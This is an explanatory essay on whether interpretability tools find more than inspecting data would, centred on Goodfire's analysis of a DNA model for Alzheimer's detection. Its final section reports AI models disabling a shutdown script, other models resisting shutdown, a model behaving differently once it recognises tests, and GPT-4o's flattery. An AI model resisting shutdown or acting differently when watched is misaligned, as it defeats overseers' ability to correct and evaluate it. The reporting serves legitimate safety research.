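# Can interpretability methods find something that inspecting the data would not?

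## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network represents and computes. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so an interpretability method uses the network's internal numbers to recover some of them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) uses the word "insight" for any such finding about how a model represents or processes its inputs.

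Many interpretability findings face a simple objection. Suppose a researcher trains a model to sort sequences into two classes, applies an interpretability method, and concludes that the model relies on sequence length. A sceptic replies that a five-minute plot of length against the label would have shown that length is predictive. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found such a pattern without examining a model. It studied SNLI, a dataset for which crowd workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the first (an entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that cannot be true (a contradiction). Half of the written sentences with at least twelve tokens (roughly, words) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

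### What the methods measure

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a list of numbers called the layer's activation for that input. A toy layer might produce the four numbers (0.2, −1.3, 0.0, 2.1) for one sentence and quite different numbers for the next. Real layers produce thousands of numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to test whether they carry a given property. To probe for length, one collects activations for 500 short and 500 long sentences, fits a dividing line, and tries it on new sentences. A good score means that the activations carry information about length, not that the network uses it. The interpretability company Goodfire gave the same caution about its own probes in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which found that DNA fragment length dominated a model's diagnosis.

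A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The activation for a French contract might be 3.1 times a "French text" feature plus 1.4 times a "legal agreement" feature, with every other feature at zero. People or language models label each feature by reading the inputs that activate it most, so this method also involves inspecting data.

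Attribution scores how much an input or internal component contributed to an output. One common method, the Shapley value, reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in output when a given input is revealed. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) explains that for a model that adds up weighted inputs, the usual version equals the input's weight times the difference between its value and its average. If each word adds 0.5 to a score and the average sentence has 8 words, the length of a 12-word sentence contributes 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 2.

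Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, tested a much more elaborate version of the sceptic's complaint than the five-minute plot. They asked whether SAEs and similar trained tools surface anything that one could not retrieve from the tools' own training data. They stored 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each with its surrounding text. A language model could then look up the stored activations nearest to a target activation, read the text around them, and average or subtract the vectors. Without seeing the passage that produced the target, it named the passage's main concepts better than an SAE or a model fine-tuned to describe activations, with coverage gains of 1.9 and 1.6 times respectively. The stored documents included too little legal text to describe congressional bills, so the researchers added some, whereas an SAE would have needed retraining.

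This is a problem for the two resource-intensive tools, but less of one for interpretability as a whole, because the retrieval system, which needs fewer resources, also works on activations. The concept task is also a slightly odd test of discovery, because anyone with the original passage could have answered by reading it.

### Inspecting the data, from cheap to costly

Dataset inspection means learning from the data without examining the model's internals, and the work involved varies widely. The simplest form is reading examples. The SNLI instructions showed workers the sentence "Two dogs are running through a field", with "animals outdoors" in the sample entailment and "to catch a stick" in the sample neutral sentence. Gururangan and colleagues found that workers wrote in the same way, using generic nouns in their entailments and adding purposes in their neutral sentences.

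Summary statistics, such as counts, averages and plots, come next. Counting words by label showed that "nobody" and "no" are associated with contradictions. These checks can also show that a dataset lacks a suspected pattern. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) plotted length by label for examples built from questions about films and found little or no correlation.

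A more systematic inspector lists every measurable property, scores how well each one alone predicts the label, and sorts the properties by score. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003) describe this kind of screen in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*. A convenient score is the AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

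The next option is a simple classifier, which combines many properties at once. Gururangan and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the workers' sentences with the original sentence hidden, so it could not judge whether one followed from the other. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives 34%. The newest option is to give a language model samples from each class and ask how they differ. This can reveal properties nobody thought to list, but each suggestion still needs a count or a plot to confirm it.

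Any of these can serve as the baseline, the simpler method that a tool must beat given the same data and comparable effort. Guyon and Elisseeff end a ten-step checklist by warning that the only advice that is almost surely valid is to "try the simplest things first".

### Three claims inside one word

"We discovered that length matters" can be a claim about the data (length varies with the label), about the model (this network uses length to produce its outputs), or about the world (length reflects something real about the disease, the language or whatever the data describe). People shift between these claims, which causes a good part of the argument over interpretability.

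Inspecting the dataset can settle the claim about the data, at least for the sample at hand, but not the claim about the model, because two models trained on the same data can work differently. One might use length and the other negation words, and the plot of the data would be the same for both.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. An attribution method that changes each input independently of the rest gives body mass index a score of zero, which is correct, since the model never receives it. A method that respects the correlations in the data gives it a nonzero score, because it varies with the inputs that the model does receive. They call the first approach "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". *Causal Analysis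 of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same distinction and notes that a drawback of changing inputs independently is that some of the resulting combinations are far from anything in the training data, and a few may be physically impossible.

SAE features are open to the same confusion. In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 online dialogue among safety researchers, one reader imagined a network that draws animals from fifty internal variables such as furriness and tail length. An SAE trained on its activations might well return "giraffe" and "elephant" features because the requests are for giraffes and elephants, even though the drawing layers compute only with the fifty variables. Another reader answered that language models are different because they handle many tasks but only about one on any given input, so there is real sparse structure for an SAE to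 find. Both points seem right, but neither is enough to tell whether the model uses a particular feature.

Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, can also provide evidence about the model. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that their premise-blind classifier got right and examples that it got wrong, then tested three strong models on each part. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The gap suggests that the models rely on the workers' verbal habits, but it does not show that they rely on length in particular, and the hard examples may be harder for other reasons too. A participant in the 2023 dialogue raised the general challenge: "could we have learned these facts by just playing with the model?" Sometimes the answer is clearly yes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), a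 broadly sympathetic survey, notes that people caught the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o model by watching its behaviour, and that as far as the public knows, no one had warned of it from analysing the model's internals.

Neither the data nor the model is enough to establish a claim about the world. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that SNLI's entailments were short because workers often made them by deleting words from the original sentence. They found that 8.8% of entailments used only words from that sentence, compared with 0.2% of the other two kinds. If so, the short length comes from a labour-saving habit and not from entailment itself. The habit is a confounder, something that varies with the outcome in the data and so makes an unrelated property look predictive. Chen and colleagues could check a claim about the world only by simulating the outcome themselves. They took real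 measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Attributions that were true to the data then recovered more of the 40 than attributions that were true to the model. With a real drug, the relevant genes aren't known in advance, so checking the attributions requires an experiment.

### What a search costs

So far the sceptic has a strong case on claims about the data, because inspection can find a pattern if it is there. Whether it would in practice depends on quantities such as the size of the dataset and how rare the pattern is.

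A hypothetical dataset has 400 examples, half positive and half negative, with 1,000 yes-or-no properties measured for each. In one version, property A is present in every positive example and no negative one, so its AUROC is 1.0. Testing each property on its own puts A at the top after 1,000 quick tests, so an interpretability method that finds A saves no work.

In another version, A is noise and the label is the exclusive-or of properties B and C, so an example is positive when exactly one of them is present. Each of the four combinations of B and C occurs 100 times, so B is present in 100 of the 200 positives and 100 of the 200 negatives. If we draw a random positive and a random negative, only the positive has B a quarter of the time, only the negative has it a quarter of the time, and they tie the other half. Ties count as half a win, so B's AUROC is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is chance,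 and the same is true of C. Used together, B and C give an AUROC of 1.0. Guyon and Elisseeff use the same construction to show that "two variables that are useless by themselves can be useful together." A linear classifier misses this relationship, and so does a search that adds one property at a time and keeps whatever helps, because neither B nor C helps until the other is included.

The remaining option is to test pairs. There are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 of them, which takes about eight minutes at a thousand tests a second. A rule that needs three properties requires testing 166 million triples, which takes nearly two days, and one that needs four requires testing 41 billion combinations, which takes more than a year. Chance matches are also a problem. If the exclusive-or held in 60% of the examples, some thirty or forty of the 499,500 pairs would match it by luck, as would more than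 ten thousand triples. Gene data can be far worse. Guyon and Elisseeff mention studies with fewer than 100 patients and up to 60,000 variables, which form 1.8 billion pairs.

A trained network may already have done some of the searching. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, start from the fact that two inputs can interact only if both feed into a common hidden unit, one of the network's intermediate numbers. At each unit in the first layer they take the smaller of the two input weights, multiply it by an estimate of the unit's influence on the output, and add up the results:

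strength(B, C) = Σᵢ zᵢ · min(|wᵢB|, |wᵢC|)

For larger groups, they consider only the most heavily weighted inputs at each unit. With 1,000 properties and 140 first-layer units, this leaves about 140,000 candidate groups of all sizes, compared with 166 million possible triples alone. On ten invented functions, the method identified interacting pairs with an average AUROC of 0.92, against 0.87 for a method that tests combinations one by one. On larger groups it did about as well as that method in a tiny fraction of the time. These were rediscoveries, since the researchers had written the functions, and the method can have trouble when several interactions share the same inputs. It also cannot detect an interaction that the network did not learn in training.

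Black-box methods can shorten a search as well. In "Her acting never fails to impress", scoring words singly credits "never" and "fails" each with positive sentiment and misses that only the pair is positive. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) look for such combinations by masking chosen sets of words and decoding the changes in output with an error-correcting code. This takes tens of thousands of model runs for about 1,000 inputs, and it works because a few small combinations usually account for most of an output. The follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), found that outside sentiment analysis, SPEX did not collect enough masked runs to beat a method that scores inputs singly at identifying the most influential inputs, so SPEX does not always shorten the search.

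Once a tool has named B and C, anybody can confirm them with one test on the original data, and the sceptic can truthfully say that the pattern was there all along. But finding them without the tool could have taken half a million tests. A definition from data mining fits this case. Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, called a discovery non-trivial when it involves some search or inference, unlike computing a predefined quantity such as an average. Length becomes a predefined quantity once somebody lists it as something to measure, but getting the right property onto that list also takes work, which no count of pairs and triples includes. Whether a finding is non-trivial therefore depends on how much work the search would have taken without the tool, as well as on whether the pattern is in the data.

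## DNA fragment length in an Alzheimer's blood test

In January 2026, Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that trains AI models to study brain diseases, published an analysis of Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of human DNA. Prima Mente had adapted Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, and the two companies concluded that the model relied mainly on the length of the DNA fragments in the blood. A much simpler classifier that received only length statistics then separated patients from healthy people in a second group. Goodfire presented fragment length as a new class of biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) for Alzheimer's and credited interpretability with finding it. The obvious objection is that anyone can measure fragment length directly from the data.

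### Why DNA in the blood comes in standard lengths

Dying cells release DNA, and some of it ends up in the bloodstream as short pieces called cell-free DNA. Inside a living cell, DNA winds around protein spools, and a spool with its DNA is called a nucleosome. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* gives the usual explanation for the lengths of the pieces. About 147 base pairs (the paired letters of the genetic code) wrap around the spool, and a linker protein holds about 20 more in place. Enzymes cut most easily in the exposed stretches between spools, so the most common fragment in blood plasma is about 167 base pairs long. Fragment length therefore carries some information about how the dead cell packed its DNA, which differs between tissues and can change with disease.

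Another source of information is methylation, the attachment of small chemical tags called methyl groups to some of the Cs in the DNA sequence. These tags help control which genes are active. A neuron and a white blood cell from the same person have practically the same sequence but different tags, so the tags on a fragment are a clue to which kind of cell released it. Earlier blood tests for Alzheimer's had used methylation, and Goodfire expected Pleiades to depend on it too.

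### How Goodfire arrived at length

Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing either one DNA letter or a marker for a methyl group. The model first learned to predict the next token and then to reconstruct sequences. The largest version, which Goodfire studied, has 7 billion weights. For the Alzheimer's task, Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a diagnosis, and the patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The samples yielded more than 30 billion fragments, and the researchers kept those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease. Pleiades computed activations for each fragment, and a second network combined them into one summary per region, then one per person, and finally a prediction.

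Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades, whose activations feed the second network. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well. They didn't show which of these properties the diagnosis depended on. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the same layer and scored its features with gradient attribution, which usually multiplies a feature's activation by the rate at which the output changes as that activation rises. For example, if a feature has an activation of 3 and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the Alzheimer's score, its attribution is 0.6. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

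To see how Pleiades represents length, Goodfire then projected the fragments' activations onto the three directions in which they vary most. Fragments of increasing length traced a smooth U-shaped curve. Goodfire measured how sharply the curve bends at each length, reasoning that the model might encode length with special precision where the bend was unusual.

The post's two descriptions of the result seem to conflict. The results section reports minimum curvature around 167 base pairs, while the discussion says curvature peaks at 147 and 167. Curvature is the rate at which a path changes direction, so it is lowest where the path is straightest and highest where it bends most. One of the descriptions is wrong unless one passage is referring to the radius of curvature, which is smallest at the sharpest bend.

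Either way, curvature is weak evidence for Goodfire's suggestion that the model devotes extra capacity to these lengths. A model encodes length more precisely when its representations of, say, 166 and 167 base pairs are further apart, and the curve through those representations can bend sharply without increasing that distance. Most fragments in plasma are close to 167 base pairs long, so a model that learned to predict such fragments might represent that length differently even if none of the donors had been ill.

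Finally, Goodfire tried to reproduce the diagnosis without Pleiades. For each of 354 regions, it computed seven length statistics, including the mean, the median, percentiles and the share of fragments in certain size ranges. This gave 2,478 candidates. Goodfire then resampled the training group 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that its selection procedure picked in at least 90 of the resamples. It used these as inputs to a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

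Resampling protects against results that depend on a few individuals, but less well against chance patterns in the whole group. Every resample draws on the same 81 people, so a chance pattern among them tends to reappear. Even if none of the 2,478 candidates were related to Alzheimer's, about 50 would have an AUROC above 0.65 or below 0.35 in a group of 81 by chance. The candidates should therefore be judged by their performance on new people.

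### What 25 people can show

The 25 new people came from another cohort, OPTIMA, which differed from the training group in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample collection and sequencing. Goodfire also applied the same selection procedure to methylation statistics and estimates of which cell types the fragments came from, to compare fragment length with the signals that earlier Alzheimer's studies had used.

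| Input to the classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |
| All three, tested on Parkinson's data | 0.51 | 0.41–0.62 |

The lower end of the interval for length is just above 0.5, so length probably carries some signal in OPTIMA. The strength of that signal is very uncertain, since a test scoring 0.56 would be nearly useless and one scoring 0.95 would be excellent.

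The evidence that fragment length predicts better than methylation is weaker than their scores of 0.78 and 0.55 suggest. Goodfire reports only a separate interval for each score, and the two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. Overlap does not prove that the scores are equal, because the difference between them has its own interval. A rough calculation that treats the two classifiers' errors as independent puts the difference at 0.23, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. Both classifiers ranked the same 25 people, so their errors may well be related, and a paired comparison could give a narrower interval. On these figures, length is more likely to be the better predictor, but the data don't rule out that methylation is equally good.

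The claim that methylation and cell type add predictive information beyond fragment length has even less support. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, AUROC would be the fraction of the 12 × 13 = 156 patient-healthy pairs ranked correctly. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change it by 13/156, or about 0.08, which is more than the improvement from 0.78 to 0.84.

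It is also hard to judge how closely the regression matches the full model. Decoding Bio's newsletter *BioByte 146* gives an AUROC of 0.82 for Pleiades in the original preprint, close to the regression's 0.78. But Goodfire describes the regression as predicting the diagnosis, not Pleiades' output, and two classifiers can have similar scores while making mistakes about different people. Comparing their predictions person by person would be a more direct check.

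### The objection, premise by premise

*Methodological disaster zone*, a set of notes to a rap verse about interpretability, mentions the general complaint that advanced interpretability methods often do no better than simple data analysis. Applied to Pleiades, the complaint becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Fragment length is visible in the raw input.
2. Researchers were already using fragment length to detect cancer.
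3. A screen of standard fragment statistics would have included length and ranked it highly.
4. Goodfire reports no such screen as a baseline for the discovery.

If all four hold, the work does not show that examining Pleiades's internals revealed something that inspecting the data would have missed. This would be true even if Goodfire were entirely right about how Pleiades works and about Alzheimer's.

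Fragment length is visible in the data, since measuring it only takes counting letters. It also has a history in cancer research. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, trace the name "fragmentomics" to a 2012 patent that used shorter fragments to tell cancer patients from healthy people. *Fragment size and level of cell-free DNA provide prognostic information* reports a difference in a simple measurement, the median fragment length: 176.5 base pairs in healthy people, 170 in people with locally advanced pancreatic cancer and 167 in those whose cancer had spread. Goodfire cites the cancer literature and used it to choose the seven length statistics.

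There were also precedents outside cancer. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* found that stroke patients had a larger share of fragments between 300 and 400 base pairs than healthy people, the opposite of the shift seen in cancer. A closer precedent is *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a 2024 poster by Heuer, Hsu and colleagues about a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. They took 192 blood samples from two cohorts, drew 10,000 fragments from each sample and compared average lengths. After adjustment for age, sex and ethnicity, patients had shorter fragments in both cohorts, clearly in one (p < 0.001) and narrowly in the other (p = 0.047). This is the same comparison of length against diagnosis as the sceptic's plot, made for another neurodegenerative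 disease well over a year before Goodfire's post.

Fragment length had been studied in Alzheimer's before Goodfire's work. Liu and colleagues describe a 2020 conference abstract by Santamaria and others that compared Alzheimer's patients with healthy older people. The total amount of cell-free DNA was similar, but the patients had less of it at the peaks around 166 and 500 base pairs. This conflicts with Goodfire's statement that the literature had tied the disease to methylation "but not fragment length". Goodfire's narrower statement, that nobody had explored fragment patterns in Alzheimer's systematically, may still be fair, because one exploratory abstract is hardly a systematic study.

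The premise about the screen is the hardest to settle because the simplest such screen had already failed. In *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues (2025) measured fragment size in 35 patients and 35 healthy people. The medians were 167 and 165 base pairs, a difference well within chance (p = 0.451). This result is compatible with the 2020 abstract, which several of the same researchers worked on, because the heights of two peaks can change without moving the median. But anyone who had relied on the median would have ruled out fragment length.

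Goodfire's regression could not have used an overall difference in fragment length, because its only inputs were ranks. To reduce technical differences between samples, Goodfire ranked the regions within each person on each statistic. Suppose three regions have mean lengths of 160, 165 and 170 base pairs in one person. Their ranks are 1, 2 and 3. If every fragment were five base pairs shorter, the means would be 155, 160 and 165, and the ranks would be the same. If only the middle region changed, from 165 to 155, it would drop to rank 1. The finding is therefore that certain regions have unusually short or long fragments compared with other regions in the same person. The regression does not test whether Alzheimer's patients have shorter DNA fragments overall.

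This protects Goodfire against the crudest form of the objection. A five-minute plot of average length against diagnosis might well have shown nothing.

A stronger sceptical argument is that a screen of standard statistics could have found fragment length, because Goodfire later ran roughly such a screen. It applied the same selection procedure to three families of statistics (length, methylation and cell type), and length performed best. The comparison didn't need Pleiades, except perhaps for choosing the size ranges, which Goodfire based partly on the curve in the activations. The relevant values, 147 and 167, were already standard in nucleosome biology. At a thousand tests a second, scoring all 2,478 length candidates individually takes under three seconds. Computing them from the sequencing data takes much longer, but Goodfire had to do that for the regression anyway.

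Goodfire does not report having someone screen the data before seeing inside the model. Its comparison with methylation and cell type tests whether fragment length predicts Alzheimer's better than those earlier signals do, not whether an SAE would find length sooner than inspecting the data directly would.

### Goodfire's reply: triage

Goodfire describes its contribution as "interpretability as a tool for hypothesis triage", meaning deciding which of many possible signals to investigate first. It does not claim that fragment length was invisible in the data. Goodfire's customer page, *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, says Prima Mente wanted this help because the model might have been using any of thousands of signals. Laboratory time is expensive, so the company had to choose which ones to test.

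Triage is a reasonable goal, because a pattern can be in the data and still take work to find, but the reply succeeds only if the tool shortened the search. There were two searches. The smaller was among perhaps ten families of signals, including length, methylation and cell type. Liu and colleagues list others, such as the letters at which fragments end, their single-stranded overhangs, and the positions of nucleosomes along the genome. The SAE and the attribution scores helped with this search. The larger search was among 2,478 combinations of statistic and region, and an ordinary statistical procedure was used to narrow them down. The customer page's phrase "thousands of possible biomarkers" suggests that triage refers to the larger search, but the interpretability tools contributed mainly to the smaller one.

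Even so, ten options can be too many if each needs a new cohort and a year of laboratory work, and two facts count in Goodfire's favour. First, the team expected methylation to dominate, in line with the published work it was building on, and the analysis changed the team's mind. The judgement of informed people therefore serves as a baseline of sorts. Second, Goodfire says it analysed the model before running the regression, and length then transferred to OPTIMA while methylation did not. A screen of only the 81 training samples might not have revealed that difference, because with so many candidates and so few people, every family will contain some that look good. If a model's reliance on a signal tends to predict whether that signal carries over to new patients, it would provide useful information that a ranking of the training data may not.

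But this is one case, and its outcome depends on 25 people. A modest experiment could test the triage claim properly. One team would get the 81 samples and a list of standard fragment statistics, another would also get Pleiades and the SAE, and each would rank the families before anyone looked at a second cohort. If both teams put length first, the tools would have saved no effort. If the team without the model put methylation first, or dropped length after finding similar medians, as Macías and colleagues did, Goodfire would have a strong reply to the objection.

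In some public statements, the company has claimed more than triage. On the *Don't Fight Backprop* episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Goodfire's Dan Balsam called the work one of the first examples, maybe the first, of learning something new by studying a model. He also called it an early pilot study that needs more cohorts. "Something new" is too strong for the idea that fragment length might matter, because the 2020 abstract on Alzheimer's and the 2024 poster on a related disease were already public. It better describes the particular result, a classifier built from relative lengths in 11 combinations of region and statistic, if that result holds up.

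### From the model to the disease

Showing that Pleiades uses fragment length requires different evidence from showing that length marks Alzheimer's. The main evidence that Pleiades uses length is that nine influential features correlate with it. But length also correlates with other things. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. A feature that tracks length may therefore also carry information about methylation, and an attribution score doesn't show which information the second network uses. The regression is somewhat reassuring because it found a usable signal in length alone. But it worked from ranks, whereas Pleiades receives the fragments themselves, so the two may not use the same signal.

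A more convincing test would be to trim fragments in software while keeping their methylation rate the same, run them through Pleiades and see whether the predicted diagnosis changes. This needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The customer page mentions removing the dominant signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no figures. Pleiades probably makes heavy use of something close to length, but Balsam's statement that it depended on length "overwhelmingly" goes somewhat beyond the published evidence.

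The problem with the claim about the disease is that an unusual number of confounders can affect fragment length. Liu and colleagues report that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can both alter the distribution of lengths. In one common kind of tube, white blood cells release more of their own DNA the longer the sample waits. Freezing and thawing, storage temperature and the chemistry used to prepare DNA for sequencing can also affect the results. In healthy people, the share of fragments between 70 and 150 base pairs rose within half an hour of a meal, but the trend had reversed two hours after eating.

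Such an effect could look like Alzheimer's if patients gave blood at a busy memory clinic, where the tubes sat until the afternoon, while healthy volunteers visited a research unit that processed samples at once. Every patient's sample would then contain extra DNA from white blood cells, and a model trained on these samples could diagnose Alzheimer's quite accurately by detecting the delay. Matching patients and controls on age and sex, as Prima Mente did, would not prevent this.

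Goodfire's use of ranks removes part of this risk, because the ranks would stay the same if a delay shortened all fragments equally. The effect of extra DNA from white blood cells is harder to remove. The 354 regions differ between cell types, so a change in the mixture of cells could alter fragment lengths more in some regions than in others. Goodfire found that regions associated with both neural and immune cells contributed to the regression, and suggested that DNA from both kinds of cell is altered in Alzheimer's. A difference in handling could also produce the immune part of that pattern. A change in the mixture of cells should have helped the classifier based on cell type, which scored only 0.54, but the interval runs from 0.31 to 0.78, so the score is weak evidence against this explanation.

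Such problems do occur in Alzheimer's research. Macías and colleagues found that about half of their samples contained long stretches of DNA that should not have been there, probably because intact DNA from blood cells had leaked in. This long DNA made up 55% of the DNA in patients and 42% in healthy people, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Samples with more of it had higher methylation readings, so the researchers adjusted all their later analyses for it. If something similar affected the Oxford or OPTIMA samples, it could have made methylation transfer badly between the two cohorts. Fragment length would then look better by comparison without being a better marker of disease.

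The OPTIMA result rules out quirks confined to the first group, such as one faulty batch of tubes, because they would not have helped the classifier in the second. It could still reflect a difference that tends to exist wherever patients and volunteers give blood in different places. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on Parkinson's, with a fairly narrow interval, and Goodfire takes this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That score counts against the idea that sick people in general have different blood samples, but only if the Parkinson's samples came from a study with the same differences in handling between patients and controls.

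Goodfire concedes most of this. It lists the small sample as a limitation and says that fragment length might track either real pathology or a confounder, and that only experiments can establish a mechanism. A larger study in which both groups fasted and had their blood collected in the same tubes and processed after the same delay would remove several of the rival explanations without laboratory work on mechanism.

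The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente has deployed Pleiades in a live study at 15 sites in the United Kingdom to help classify patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease. Goodfire says in its post that the length result is being validated in larger cohorts, and on its customer page that a publication will follow. The abstract of a 2026 conference paper on the model, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions tasks involving cell-free DNA but neither Alzheimer's nor fragment length.

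## Proposed standards for showing that a tool adds value

People who agree on every fact about Pleiades could still disagree about whether interpretability deserves credit for the fragment-length result, because they may expect different things from a tool. Filan (2023) interviewed the researcher Stephen Casper on a podcast and asked what we should want from interpretability tools. Casper wants them to help engineers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants measurable progress on a stand-in for some larger goal. Some social scientists look for findings that add to what people already know, and some interpretability researchers want to understand networks whether or not doing so is immediately useful.

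### Usefulness to an engineer

In February 2023, Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, began a series of posts called *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS)*. The second post, *EIS II*, tells a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users found that Google's image-recognition software often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, a skilled researcher called Alice traces the neurons and weights that handle human and gorilla faces, and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five kinds of evidence. Somebody edits the network as her hypothesis suggests, and it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data and notices how few Black people it contains. He suggests making the data more representative, and retraining the network on it mostly fixes the problem.

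In Casper's parable, Bob is the sceptic with the five-minute plot. Casper argues that Alice's work shouldn't be judged more leniently because it is more difficult or more interesting. The parable isn't evidence of how often Bob's approach wins, because Casper invented the outcome. The real outcome favoured neither character. A commenter on the post pointed out that, as of 2018, Google had just stopped the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. Another commenter defended separate standards by analogy with early electric cars, which were promising but otherwise worse than petrol cars. That may be a good reason to fund a young technology, but a claim that a tool has already discovered something still needs a comparison with simpler methods like Bob's.

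Casper comes closest to the sequence-length objection in *EIS IV*, a post about attribution methods, which score the parts of an input. Casper argues that anyone could learn what these methods show by running the model on test inputs and noting which input properties go with which outputs. Casper knew of no paper that had compared the two approaches. Testing the model is a slightly stronger baseline than plotting the data, because it can support a claim about the model.

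In the same post, Casper complains that researchers often judge attribution methods by intuition. He cites a 2021 paper in which the researchers looked at their results and called them "obviously better" than the alternatives. He also objects to demonstrations on toy problems and hand-picked examples, because they show only how a tool performs at its best.

Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on image classifiers with a planted flaw, a small pattern called a trojan trigger that changes the network's answer. They checked how closely each method's maps matched the trigger's true location. Most methods usually beat a simple edge detector, but the only one that consistently beat a blank map was a fairly simple method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013.

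A blank map is harder to beat than it sounds. The score was the average difference between the map and the truth, where the truth is 1 for pixels on the trigger and 0 everywhere else. If the trigger covers 5% of the image, a blank map has an error of 0.05. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a faint 0.1 has a larger error, 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, although anybody looking at it would spot the trigger at once. Casper concedes that a map that scores worse than a blank one may still be informative, but replies that a map could beat the blank one by highlighting one correct pixel and nothing else. Both points are fair, and they show that the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of baseline.

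*EIS IV* describes one exception to its pessimistic assessment. In a 2022 study by Ziegler and others, attributions on individual words helped people rewrite texts to fool a language classifier. This taught the researchers something new about the model, but took a lot of human effort.

By Casper's standard, Goodfire did well to test fragment length on a practical task, diagnosing new people, instead of stopping at the features' correlations with length. But its study had no equivalent of Bob, who would work from the same blood samples without Pleiades. An engineer deciding whether to pay for another interpretability analysis would care a great deal about how Goodfire got the idea, though one who only wants a diagnostic test might not.

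### Proxy tasks, with simple methods first

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks after disappointing progress. The team now checks its work on proxy tasks, which give objective feedback on a goal that nobody can test directly yet. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, a proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team also advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and to build something more complicated only when those fail.

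One of its worked cases investigates why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script. Researchers had the model solve maths problems in a computer terminal that contained the script, and warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the script even when the instructions included "please let us shut you down", which could have been a sign of self-preservation. Methods that examine internals take a lot of compute on a model of that size, so the team first read the model's reasoning. Gemini seemed confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model complied every time, and they investigated no further.

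The new prompt was a proper test of the confusion hypothesis, because the hypothesis predicted the result and could have been wrong. The result is weaker evidence about other models. Google DeepMind notes that the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

The same post describes a case in which working inside the model did help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction might itself carry something that induces bad behaviour, though Google DeepMind, which mentions this possibility, thinks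 it unlikely. Inspecting data would still have been a poor substitute. The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, which is hard when the model can recognise text that another language model wrote. However, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

Google DeepMind predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The team still considers SAEs useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they want to study, it recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

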